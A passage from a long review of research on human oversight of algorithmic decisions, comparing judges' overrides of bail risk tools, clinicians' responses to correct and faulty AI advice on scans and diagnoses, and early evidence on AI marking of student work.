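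The printout changed some of their decisions. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) give these figures in the summary of their final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, for defendants with a score of 5 for new criminal activity:

| Commissioner's decision | With the printout | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
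| Cash bail above $500 | 25% | 23% |

Low scores had the opposite effect. Greiner and colleagues report that in the trial's first year, commissioners gave a signature bond to 92% of people with a score of 2 when they had the printout and 86% when they didn't. Bail also varied less from case to case, which has some value in itself because judges treat similar defendants so differently.

But defendants behaved much the same either way. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% of cases without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Danser and colleagues also found that the printout made no significant difference, for better or worse, to violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or racial fairness.

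They offer two explanations, both of which they call best guesses. The PSA may have sorted people poorly in Dane County, where those with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under either.

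If that estimate is right, the trial had almost no benefit to detect. At a score of 5, the printout moved about 13 people in every 100 from a signature bond to cash bail. If cash bail could deter 5% of those 13, it prevented misconduct by about 0.65 people per 100. The trial is therefore better evidence about cash bail than about whether commissioners overrode the tool wisely. It also tested only the effect of showing commissioners a score, which they were free to ignore.

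The county ended randomization four years before the final report. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that staff would print the PSA for eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020.

### In Dane County, the rule alone did worse than the judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues took 1,891 cases from the trial's first year and asked what would have happened if the county had always followed its own rule. The court often disagreed with the rule, mostly in the defendant's favour. When it had the printout, it granted a signature bond in 162 of the 335 cases where the rule called for cash bail (48%), and set cash bail in 70 of the 613 cases where the rule called for a signature bond (11%). Without the printout, those rates were 57% and 15%, so seeing the recommendation made the court somewhat more likely to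 follow it.

Moving closer to the rule did not make the court's decisions significantly more accurate. Following the rule every time would have produced significantly more false positives, meaning people given cash bail who would not have missed court, committed a new crime or committed a violent crime without it. This held for each of the three outcomes separately. For violent crime, following the rule would also have produced significantly more errors overall. The researchers could estimate only a range for each of these differences, because they could not observe how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Even at the end of the range most favourable to the rule, it would have produced more false positives than the judge did.

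The researchers varied how bad wrongly demanding cash bail was relative to wrongly waiving it, because a county much more worried about crime than needless bail might prefer the rule. The rule was never clearly better at any of the weights they tried, which ranged from 0.01 to 100. With violent crime as the outcome, the judge was the better choice if wrongly demanding cash bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as wrongly waiving it. With missed court dates as the outcome, that threshold was 1.63.

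They also found that the best policy was to show the judge a recommendation only when the other scores were fairly high and the PSA had flagged a risk of violence. This would have prevented about one error in every hundred cases. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, did no better than the rule when they gave it the same facts about each defendant. Like the rule, it would have imposed cash bail on many more harmless people than the judge did, though far stronger models now exist.

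### In another city, most judges did worse than the tool

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's own points table recommended detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of recommendations to release.

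A judge who detains more people than the tool recommends may just be more cautious, so the researchers compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how many people would have missed court or been rearrested if the city had instead released the 85% with the lowest scores. Some of those people had been in jail, so the researchers used the records of lenient judges to estimate how they would have behaved if released. For each cut-off score, they plotted how many people each judge released against how many of those people missed court or were rearrested, and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. Because the judge and the tool released the same number of people, any gap between their results came from which people she released.

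On average, judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The misconduct rate among the people they released was 15.9%, but the researchers estimated that it would have been 14.7% if the city had released everyone. Taken at face value, this means that the people judges jailed would have had a lower misconduct rate, on average, than the people they released.

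The other 10% of judges outperformed the tool. More accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants of equal risk more evenly.

The comparison with chance is much less certain, because the 69% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, while the 90% has one of about 6. Luck can't explain the whole pattern, because judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second (a correlation of 0.64). But the estimates for individual judges are too noisy for the city to identify reliably which of them should be overriding the tool. Override rates didn't help either, because they were similar for good and bad judges.

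Judges might also have had goals other than reducing overall misconduct. If a judge cares only about preventing grave crimes, a study that counts missed court dates won't accurately measure how well she does. Angelova and colleagues tested this by weighting each offence by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the tool.

### Why both results can be right

The mid-Atlantic judges had little chance to learn information the tool lacked. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, without hearing from the defendant or either lawyer. The hearing took place by video, generally lasted less than five minutes, and almost never included a prosecutor. The Dane County commissioners had a sworn account of the alleged offense and sometimes heard from both sides. If human review improves decisions by adding facts the tool lacks, the improvement is more likely to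 appear in Dane County.

The studies also made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the county's rule as written, which was stricter than she was. The rule called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the court set it in about 25% when working without the rule. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness before making their comparisons.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 50 of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent crime. The rule requires cash bail from 360 people, including 30 of the 50, so it burdens 330 harmless people and misses 20 dangerous ones, for 350 errors. The judge requires cash bail from 250 people, including 15 of the 50, so she burdens 235 harmless people and misses 35 dangerous ones, for 270 errors. The rule is better at identifying dangerous people, who make up 8.3% of those it selects and 6% of those she selects.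 The judge makes fewer errors because she requires bail less often and nearly all defendants are harmless. The Dane County method would favour the judge, and the mid-Atlantic method would favour the rule.

The Dane County result may therefore mainly show that the county's rule was too strict, which the county could have fixed by rewriting it. It is weaker evidence that the judge could distinguish dangerous people from harmless ones more accurately than the PSA. The mid-Atlantic study tested that ability directly, and most judges there lacked it.

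### What the better judges did differently

The better and worse judges in the mid-Atlantic city treated the facts on the tool's list in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts alone, and the two models performed almost identically. The worse judges did worse than the model that imitated them, but the better judges did better than theirs, so they must have been getting something useful from information the tool lacked.

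The worse judges were much less likely than the better judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though these were poor predictors of misconduct. They were more likely to release people whose reports noted aggravating factors, which were good predictors. In a survey about what mattered when they set money bail, the worse judges gave far more weight to demographic facts such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

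The better and worse judges also reacted differently after hearing the case of someone arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while on release. Such a case gives almost no information about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person. Over their next four shifts, the worse judges cut their release rate by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate did not change significantly.

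At a given risk score, the better judges set money bail about 10 percentage points less often. They were more likely to order supervision (by 12.8 points), drug or alcohol conditions (9.3) and no contact with the victim (7.2). These differences complicate the claim that they were better at prediction. If supervision or treatment keeps people out of trouble, part of these judges' success came from the conditions they set for the people they released. A tool that only recommends release or detention can't be expected to match that part. It would still be a reason to value good judges when a court decides whether to keep its judges.

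### When the judge has other aims

The best-known estimate of how much an algorithm could improve judges' bail decisions comes from a simulation that did not include overrides. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine learning model on several hundred thousand New York City bail cases. As one check, they took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the model select which of them to detain until the release rate matched a stricter judge's. Because all of these defendants had been released, the researchers knew how each one had behaved.

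They estimated that the model could cut missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 42% without more missed dates. A court would get these gains only if it let the model decide. If judges only see the score, the gain depends on how they use it.

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores to use when sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies such as theft, fraud and drug offences. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

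Age was part of the reason. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less to blame. A sentence should reflect what the offender deserves as well as the risk of reoffending, as the court in *State v. Loomis* recognised. A lenient sentence for a 20-year-old may therefore not have been a mistake, even if it looks like a bad override when judged only by reoffending. This defence is weaker for bail decisions, which are mostly about prediction.

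The main evidence on parole boards comes from Pennsylvania, where the board began using machine learning forecasts that distinguished people likely to be arrested for a violent crime from those likely to be arrested for a nonviolent one. Berk (2017), who had worked on the forecasts, evaluated them in *An impact assessment of machine learning risk forecasts on parole board decisions and recidivism*. The board released about as many people as before but chose different ones. On balance, the evidence suggested that rearrests fell for both violent and nonviolent crimes.

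Pennsylvania's board could read a forecast and disagree with it, whereas Louisiana's can't hear the case of a prisoner with a moderate or high TIGER score. The Pennsylvania result supports giving a board better forecasts, but it doesn't show whether the board did better or worse when it rejected them. The study was also not quite a randomised trial.

### Experiments with the answers known

Researchers can avoid the selective labels problem in a laboratory by using only past defendants whom courts released. Ben Green, who wrote the survey of 41 oversight policies, and Yiling Chen did this in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They asked members of the public to estimate defendants' risk, and showed some of them a tool's forecast. Those who saw the forecast predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the forecast alone. They were also poor at judging how accurate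 they or the tool had been. The forecast raised their estimates more for black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

In a later experiment, published in 2021 as *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen asked 2,140 people for decisions as well as predictions. Seeing a forecast made people react more strongly to risk when they decided whom to detain, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. A score can therefore change how much weight a reviewer gives to risk as well as her estimate of it. None of these participants was a judge, and judges have training and more information. But the first experiment fits what happened in the mid-Atlantic city, where professionals who had a forecast also did worse than the forecast alone.

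### Hotline workers who rejected faulty scores

The clearest sign that overrides can help comes from a software fault at a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers decide which reports to investigate with the help of a score that a statistical model calculates from county records. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, and a supervisor must approve any exception. For a time, the system fed the model some wrong inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low.

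In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later calculated what the scores should have been and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The workers had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's history themselves, so a wrong score could contradict what they already knew. A mid-Atlantic judge reading a report before a five-minute hearing had much less information to check the score against.

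The study shows that workers resisted bad scores, but it doesn't show that children were safer. Another study of the same county, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, found that if the county had followed the tool alone, the rates at which it investigated reports about Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points. The workers' decisions reduced the difference to 9 points. Even equal rates wouldn't prove that each decision was right, but human review reduced a disparity here, whereas New York City's judges introduced one.

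### Too much deference or too little?

Automation bias is not the main problem in these courtrooms, because judges reject the tools' advice all the time. In New York City, the pretrial tool recommended release without conditions in 88% of cases between 2021 and 2023. Judges followed that recommendation in 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent ones, according to Shang (2025), who reports the Data Collaborative for Justice's findings in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*

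Even when judges respond to a new tool, the effect can fade. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) examines Travis County, Texas, which introduced risk assessment overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the effect did not last beyond two months.

The evidence suggests that judges defer too little when a tool recommends release. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared judges who usually followed recommendations to release with judges who seldom did. The judges who usually followed them released more than three times as many people, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller where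 judges followed the tool more often.

Overrides in the other direction are harder to judge. The mid-Atlantic judges released about half of the people the tool recommended detaining, and these people were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be rearrested than people released on the tool's advice. The city's overall figures imply rates of roughly three in ten and one in seven, respectively. The first group was riskier, as the tool predicted, but detaining all of them would have meant jailing about seven people who neither missed court nor were rearrested for every three who did one or the other. A judge who refuses to do that may accept the tool's risk estimates but think jail requires a higher risk.

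## Do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

Judges often reject a tool's advice. Clinicians accept wrong advice in some experiments and ignore correct advice in others. Both mistakes are easier to count in medicine than in bail cases, because surgery, a biopsy or a panel of specialists can usually establish the right answer. The systems in this section are mostly neural networks that read images and language models that suggest diagnoses, but some researchers wrote the advice themselves and presented it as an AI's.

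### Wrong suggestions on scans

In the experiment usually treated as the benchmark, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 (30%) were wrong.

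| Radiologists | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally when the suggestions were right. More experienced readers did better when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists then gave the right category less than half the time. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic could send a healthy woman for more tests.

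These falls don't measure how much harm the AI did. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not compare the results with how the radiologists read without AI. The radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 images anyway, and choosing the wrong category doesn't always mean missing a cancer.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 by a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten people read mammograms alone, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions. The tool was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases in the final test set (47%). It had missed the cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in the other 14.

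On the cancers the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These missed cancers are omission errors. On the healthy images the tool had wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared 39% with AI, up from 21% without it. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers saw something worrying when they read it alone, but only two did after the tool marked three regions with scores of 10 to 35 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured them.

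Eye-tracking cameras showed that, on the cancers the tool missed, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often when using it (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time. These changes were small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer but dismissed it because the tool hadn't marked it. All ten readers read without AI first, so the order could also have affected the results.

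False AI findings can also mislead people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries on 20 brain scans, 10 of which carried a false AI finding. The inexperienced readers rated those 10 scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way, but three readers are too few to show that experts are immune.

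### Knee scans, where the AI helped more than it misled

Researchers in Beijing studied the mistakes a working AI tool actually made, rather than planted errors. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals checked the same 200 knee MRIs for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, a common sports injury. Each clinician read the scans twice, at least two weeks apart, once with the tool and once without. The tool was wrong on about 9% of the scans.

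With the AI tool's help, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. They still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these (45.5%), the clinician had read the scan correctly without AI but misread it with AI when the tool was also wrong. The researchers count these mistakes as automation bias.

The 45.5% is a share of the mistakes that remained after the tool had removed most of the others, so it makes the harm look larger than it was. The tool corrected 833 readings, more than six for each of the 132 that went from right to wrong. Some of those 132 would probably have gone wrong anyway, because people who read the same 200 scans twice don't always agree with themselves. On the scans that the tool got wrong, clinicians were right about 77% of the time alone and 67% with AI, so its errors lowered their accuracy by a net ten points. Comparing the scans it got right with the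 scans it got wrong, as in the mammography experiment, gives a drop from 99% to 67% for the same clinicians. That comparison makes the harm look three times as large, because scans that an AI gets wrong also tend to be hard for people.

The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all 20 denied that the AI had misled them. Before the test, the clinicians had seen examples of wrong outputs, and the researchers had warned them not to trust the tool when it displayed low confidence, yet the misled readings clustered where the displayed confidence was only 25%. The researchers simulated hiding the AI's answer on 16 risky scans and estimated that this would have prevented 55 of the 132 misled readings but lost 27 of the 833 corrections. Two of the researchers worked for a medical AI company, and three have a patent on the model.

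### Faulty advice from language models

A clinician reading a scan can check the AI's output against the image. A language model typically gives a diagnosis and reasons for it in prose, which the clinician has to check against her own knowledge.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians got recommendations without errors, while for the other half the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

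Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and all the physicians had recently learned why they shouldn't trust it blindly. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

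*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested an even less reliable AI. In the study, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each saw 21 fictional cases with recommendations from a language model, 11 of which (52%) were wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, then learned whether it had been right and won or lost points accordingly. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones.

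Before they knew the answer, participants rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than their trust in the right ones, but they often accepted the wrong ones anyway. The participants came from a paid online panel that took their word for their profession, and most were nurses, who don't usually make the diagnosis, so the 50% shouldn't be read as a rate for doctors. It is more useful as a warning to hospitals that asking staff how much they trust a tool may not show what they do with it.

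### When clinicians ignore good advice

Küper (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found almost the opposite problem among 223 dermatologists. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", then saw the AI's rating and could move the slider. They knew the AI was right about 80% of the time, and it was wrong on 5 of the 24 images (21%).

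The advice raised the dermatologists' accuracy only from 64% to 65%, while the AI alone would have scored 79%. In the 1,384 cases where a dermatologist was initially wrong and the AI was right, the advice led to a correct final answer in 139 (10%). In the 569 cases where the dermatologist was initially right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the correct answer in 487 (86%).

A person who never changed her mind would score 100% on the second figure, so a high score doesn't necessarily show good judgment. The dermatologists gave up a correct answer in 14% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and adopted a correct one in only 10% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. Their independence was therefore mostly a reluctance to change their answers. On average, they moved only very slightly further towards correct advice than towards incorrect advice. The scoring was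 also strict, because it counted any rating near the middle of the scale as wrong. This penalized careful doctors who chose a middle rating because they couldn't tell from a photo, while the researchers had made sure that the AI never gave such a rating.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists also under-use advice. They had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved the radiologists' assessments, but the AI's predictions did not on average, even though they were more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and made assessments worse when it was uncertain, much as in the knee study.

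Agarwal and colleagues compared how the radiologists combined evidence with how Bayes' rule would combine it correctly. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own, and treated the two as independent even though both came partly from the same image.

Suppose 10% of patients like this one have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees signs on the X-ray that are three times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without, so her own estimate is 3 to 9, or 25%. The AI's output is nine times as likely if the patient has pneumonia, so the AI's evidence alone gives 9 to 9, or 50%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, she should multiply them and reach 27 to 9, or 75%. If she counts the AI's evidence at half strength (taking the square root of 9), she reaches only 50%. But if both assessments rest on the same shadow,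 and the AI's output already reflects everything she saw, the right answer is 50% and multiplying would count the shadow twice. In that case, underweighting the AI's evidence would happen to offset the double counting, but the two errors don't generally cancel out, and a radiologist can't work out the right correction for a case unless she knows how much her evidence overlaps with the AI's.

Physicians also under-use language models. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial in which some physicians could use GPT-4 and others had only conventional resources. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of clinical studies, reports that the first group scored 76% and the second 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A later trial on patient care tasks did find a modest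 improvement, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Models have become much stronger since GPT-4, so physicians now lose more by ignoring them.

### Did review improve on the AI alone?

Three of these experiments report enough data to do the review calculation from the start of the report. A clinician helps if she corrects more AI errors than she introduces by changing correct outputs. The last column gives the AI error rate at which the two numbers would be equal if she still corrected the same share of wrong outputs and changed the same share of correct ones. She improves on the AI's results above that rate and makes them worse below it.

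| Reviewers | AI wrong | AI errors put right | Correct outputs spoiled | AI alone right | After review | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 30% | 20% | 20% | 70% | 62% | 51% |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 30% | 46% | 18% | 70% | 71% | 28% |
| Dermatologists, skin images | 21% | 44% | 30% | 79% | 65% | 40% |
| Clinicians, knee MRIs | 9% | 67% | under 1% | 91% | 96% | about 1% |

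The dermatologists and the very experienced radiologists corrected nearly the same share of the AI's errors, but the dermatologists did far more harm because they rejected so many correct outputs. The knee clinicians succeeded mainly because they hardly ever overruled the tool when it was right. People who worry about automation bias tend to look only at the errors a reviewer fails to correct, and on that measure alone the dermatologists would look about as useful as the very experienced radiologists.

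I would not compare the rows too closely, because the tasks and the definitions of a right answer differ. In two of the three experiments, the researchers also chose how accurate the "AI" would be, which partly determined the comparison with the AI alone. The pattern does fit a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited by Medical Economics, in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

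### Why the same profession does both

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, describe the research on these tools as mixed, with no clear reason why they help in some cases and not in others. The order of events may explain part of the difference. The dermatologists had to commit to a rating before they saw the AI's, and then mostly defended their own. The mammography readers saw the AI's suggestion while they were still deciding. This could lead the same doctor to neglect the AI's advice in one clinic and defer to it in another. None of these experiments tested both orders on the same people and images, so this explanation is a guess, though a fairly good one.

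Expertise also helps clinicians spot the AI's errors, but experts have less to gain from its help. In the knee study, clinicians without sports medicine training had 4.7 times the experts' odds of changing their answer with the AI, for better or worse. They were misled more often, but their accuracy also rose far more, from 79.0% to 95.5%, compared with 96.5% to 98.2% for the experts. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports on an MIT study of language models in which non-experts deferred to wrong diagnostic advice, while clinicians were more likely to recognise the mistakes.

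But expertise also makes people confident, even when they're wrong. According to Medical Economics, highly trained experts have the strongest tendency to override algorithms, even ones they know to be more accurate. Küper likewise found that more experienced dermatologists trusted and used the AI's advice somewhat less. Yet without the AI, dermatologists with more than five years in the field were about 64% accurate, the same as those with less experience.

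People also defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education. A radiologist can look again at a region that the AI has marked, but to check an unmarked scan she has to search all of it, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. That may be why the Nottingham readers rejected so many false marks but missed more cancers when there was no mark.

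A heavy workload probably pushes people towards the quicker response. Agreeing with a filled-in answer takes less time than working out another one, and dismissing a pop-up takes less time than investigating it, so a rushed doctor can defer to one system and ignore another. There is little direct evidence for this. Clinicians in the knee study took 9.4 seconds per scan with AI and 14.0 without. This shows that they used the tool to save time, but not that haste caused their errors. Choudhury and colleagues gave one group 45 seconds per case and the other no limit, but the groups also saw different cases, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

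A wrong answer from a language model can read like a note from a capable colleague, whereas a wrong answer from an image tool is a box in the wrong place. The language model's fluent writing may make readers less careful. Sánchez treats this as a plausible cause that researchers have yet to test directly. A suitable trial would give physicians the same wrong diagnosis in polished and in clumsy wording.

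### Do explanations help?

An obvious way to help clinicians tell good advice from bad is to show them the AI's reasons. Some of the legal rules depend on this, including the FDA's exemption for software that a clinician can check.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 572 clinicians in 13 American states each saw nine cases. They judged how likely it was that the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one, which might, for instance, predict pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the regions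 on the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

| Prediction shown | Change in accuracy without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The clinicians' accuracy started at 73%. The biased model lowered it by eleven points, and the explanations recovered about two of those, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial can't rule out a small benefit, but it shows that explanations of this kind can't be the main safeguard. A heatmap shows which part of the image affected the model's output, but not whether the conclusion follows. A doctor who sees the lungs highlighted may take it as a sign that the model used the right part of the image.

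Explanations in words might do better, because a reader can dispute them. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a more recent experiment in which radiologists got either no AI help, a bare diagnosis, a list comparing possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step account of the model's reasoning. The step-by-step account worked best, improving accuracy by 12.2% over no help and by 7.2% over the bare diagnosis.

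That is a real gain, but it may not come from catching errors. If a model is usually right, an explanation that makes readers more gullible will still raise their average accuracy, because they will accept more of the model's advice. To tell whether readers are catching errors, researchers have to report results separately for the cases where the model was wrong. Other studies that have done this found discouraging results, and Liu and colleagues note that explanations sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. In the word puzzles described earlier, people also shifted furthest towards saying yes when the AI's recommendation came with an explanation.

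So an AI's reasons are most likely to help when the clinician can check them against something else. She can look up whether a patient is on warfarin, for example, but if the AI says "this region looks abnormal", she has little to check that against.

### Laboratory error rates and real wards

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong in between a fifth and a half of the cases. Researchers make errors this common because they can't study rare ones with 27 radiologists and 40 images. The experiments could make clinicians look better or worse at catching errors than they are in practice. Clinicians who see an error every few minutes have good reason to become suspicious, so those using a more accurate tool at work may be less watchful. But the planted errors may be subtler or stranger than those a real tool makes, and participants can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a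 colleague.

The mix of patients is also unrealistic. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how this affects breast radiologists, using a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. In ordinary screening, about five in a thousand do. A radiologist who expects cancer in every second image reads a normal mammogram differently from a radiologist who has seen 150 healthy women since the last tumour.

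None of these experiments followed patients. The wrong BI-RADS categories were given on a website and harmed nobody, and in a hospital a second reader or a later scan might have corrected them. Sánchez, who graded the strength of each finding, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. I think that's fair about the size of the effect, but its direction is harder to doubt, because wrong advice made wrong answers more likely in every experiment, even among the dermatologists.

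Records from real care exist for older, simpler software. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, a smaller share than in most of the experiments. In 10% of cases, the label led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding.

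Most published figures on overrides in hospitals concern drug alerts, which appear when a prescription breaks one of the software's rules. Clinicians reject far more of these alerts than they accept. In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2018) examined three years of alerts at a large teaching hospital and found that doctors overrode 73% of the warnings about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs.

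False alarms, which were also a problem with Epic's sepsis model, explain only some of the overrides. Nanji and colleagues also checked whether the overrides were justified and found that about 60% were, though this depended heavily on the kind of alert. Doctors were right more than 95% of the time when they dismissed a warning about a duplicate drug or an allergy, but only about 2% of the time when they dismissed advice to change a prescription because of the patient's poor kidney function.

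## What happens when teachers and examiners check AI judgments of students?

There is much less evidence on human review in education than in courts or clinics. One large experiment tests whether teachers correct a wrong mark that they think came from an AI. For AI-writing detectors, exam monitoring and dropout warnings, researchers have mostly tested the software or people's unaided judgment, and rarely a person checking the software. The evidence on marking is mainly about language models, though Texas uses an older kind of scoring engine. The other tools are mostly machine learning models that produce a flag or a risk score.

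The stakes differ too. A teacher makes hundreds of small judgments a term. One wrong homework mark rarely matters, and a school can usually correct a mark later. But most of the people affected are children, who may not know they can object, and the harm can build slowly. A pupil whose work is repeatedly undermarked may end up in a lower class and drop the subject two years later, without anyone tracing this back to the software. A few decisions, such as a final exam grade or a finding of cheating, are as serious as many court decisions, and EU law treats several uses of AI in education as high-risk.

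### Marking

An AI marker returns a mark, often with a short justification. The reviewer is supposed to check the mark against the student's work and the mark scheme, and it helps if she knows whether the software tends to mark too high or too low.

On essays, language models tend to give marks near the middle. A team led by the University of Cambridge had three leading systems, including the latest versions of Claude and ChatGPT as of April 2026, mark more than 750 undergraduate essays. *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that the AI's mark fell in the same degree class as the human's only about half the time. It also reports that an essay a human marked at 75, a solid first, got several points less from every system, and one marked at 50 got several points more. Part of this gap would also appear with a second human marker, because some essays marked at 75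 had a generous first marker. Newer models may do better.

AI grading of handwritten university exams showed a different bias. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) found that an AI's total marks had a correlation of 0.97 with a human's but were 0.68 marks higher on average. Correlation can't reveal this bias, because adding the same amount to every script's mark leaves the correlation unchanged. The study recommends human review of every grade, but an examiner checking one script at a time would struggle to notice a difference of two-thirds of a mark. The researchers found the bias only by comparing a whole batch.

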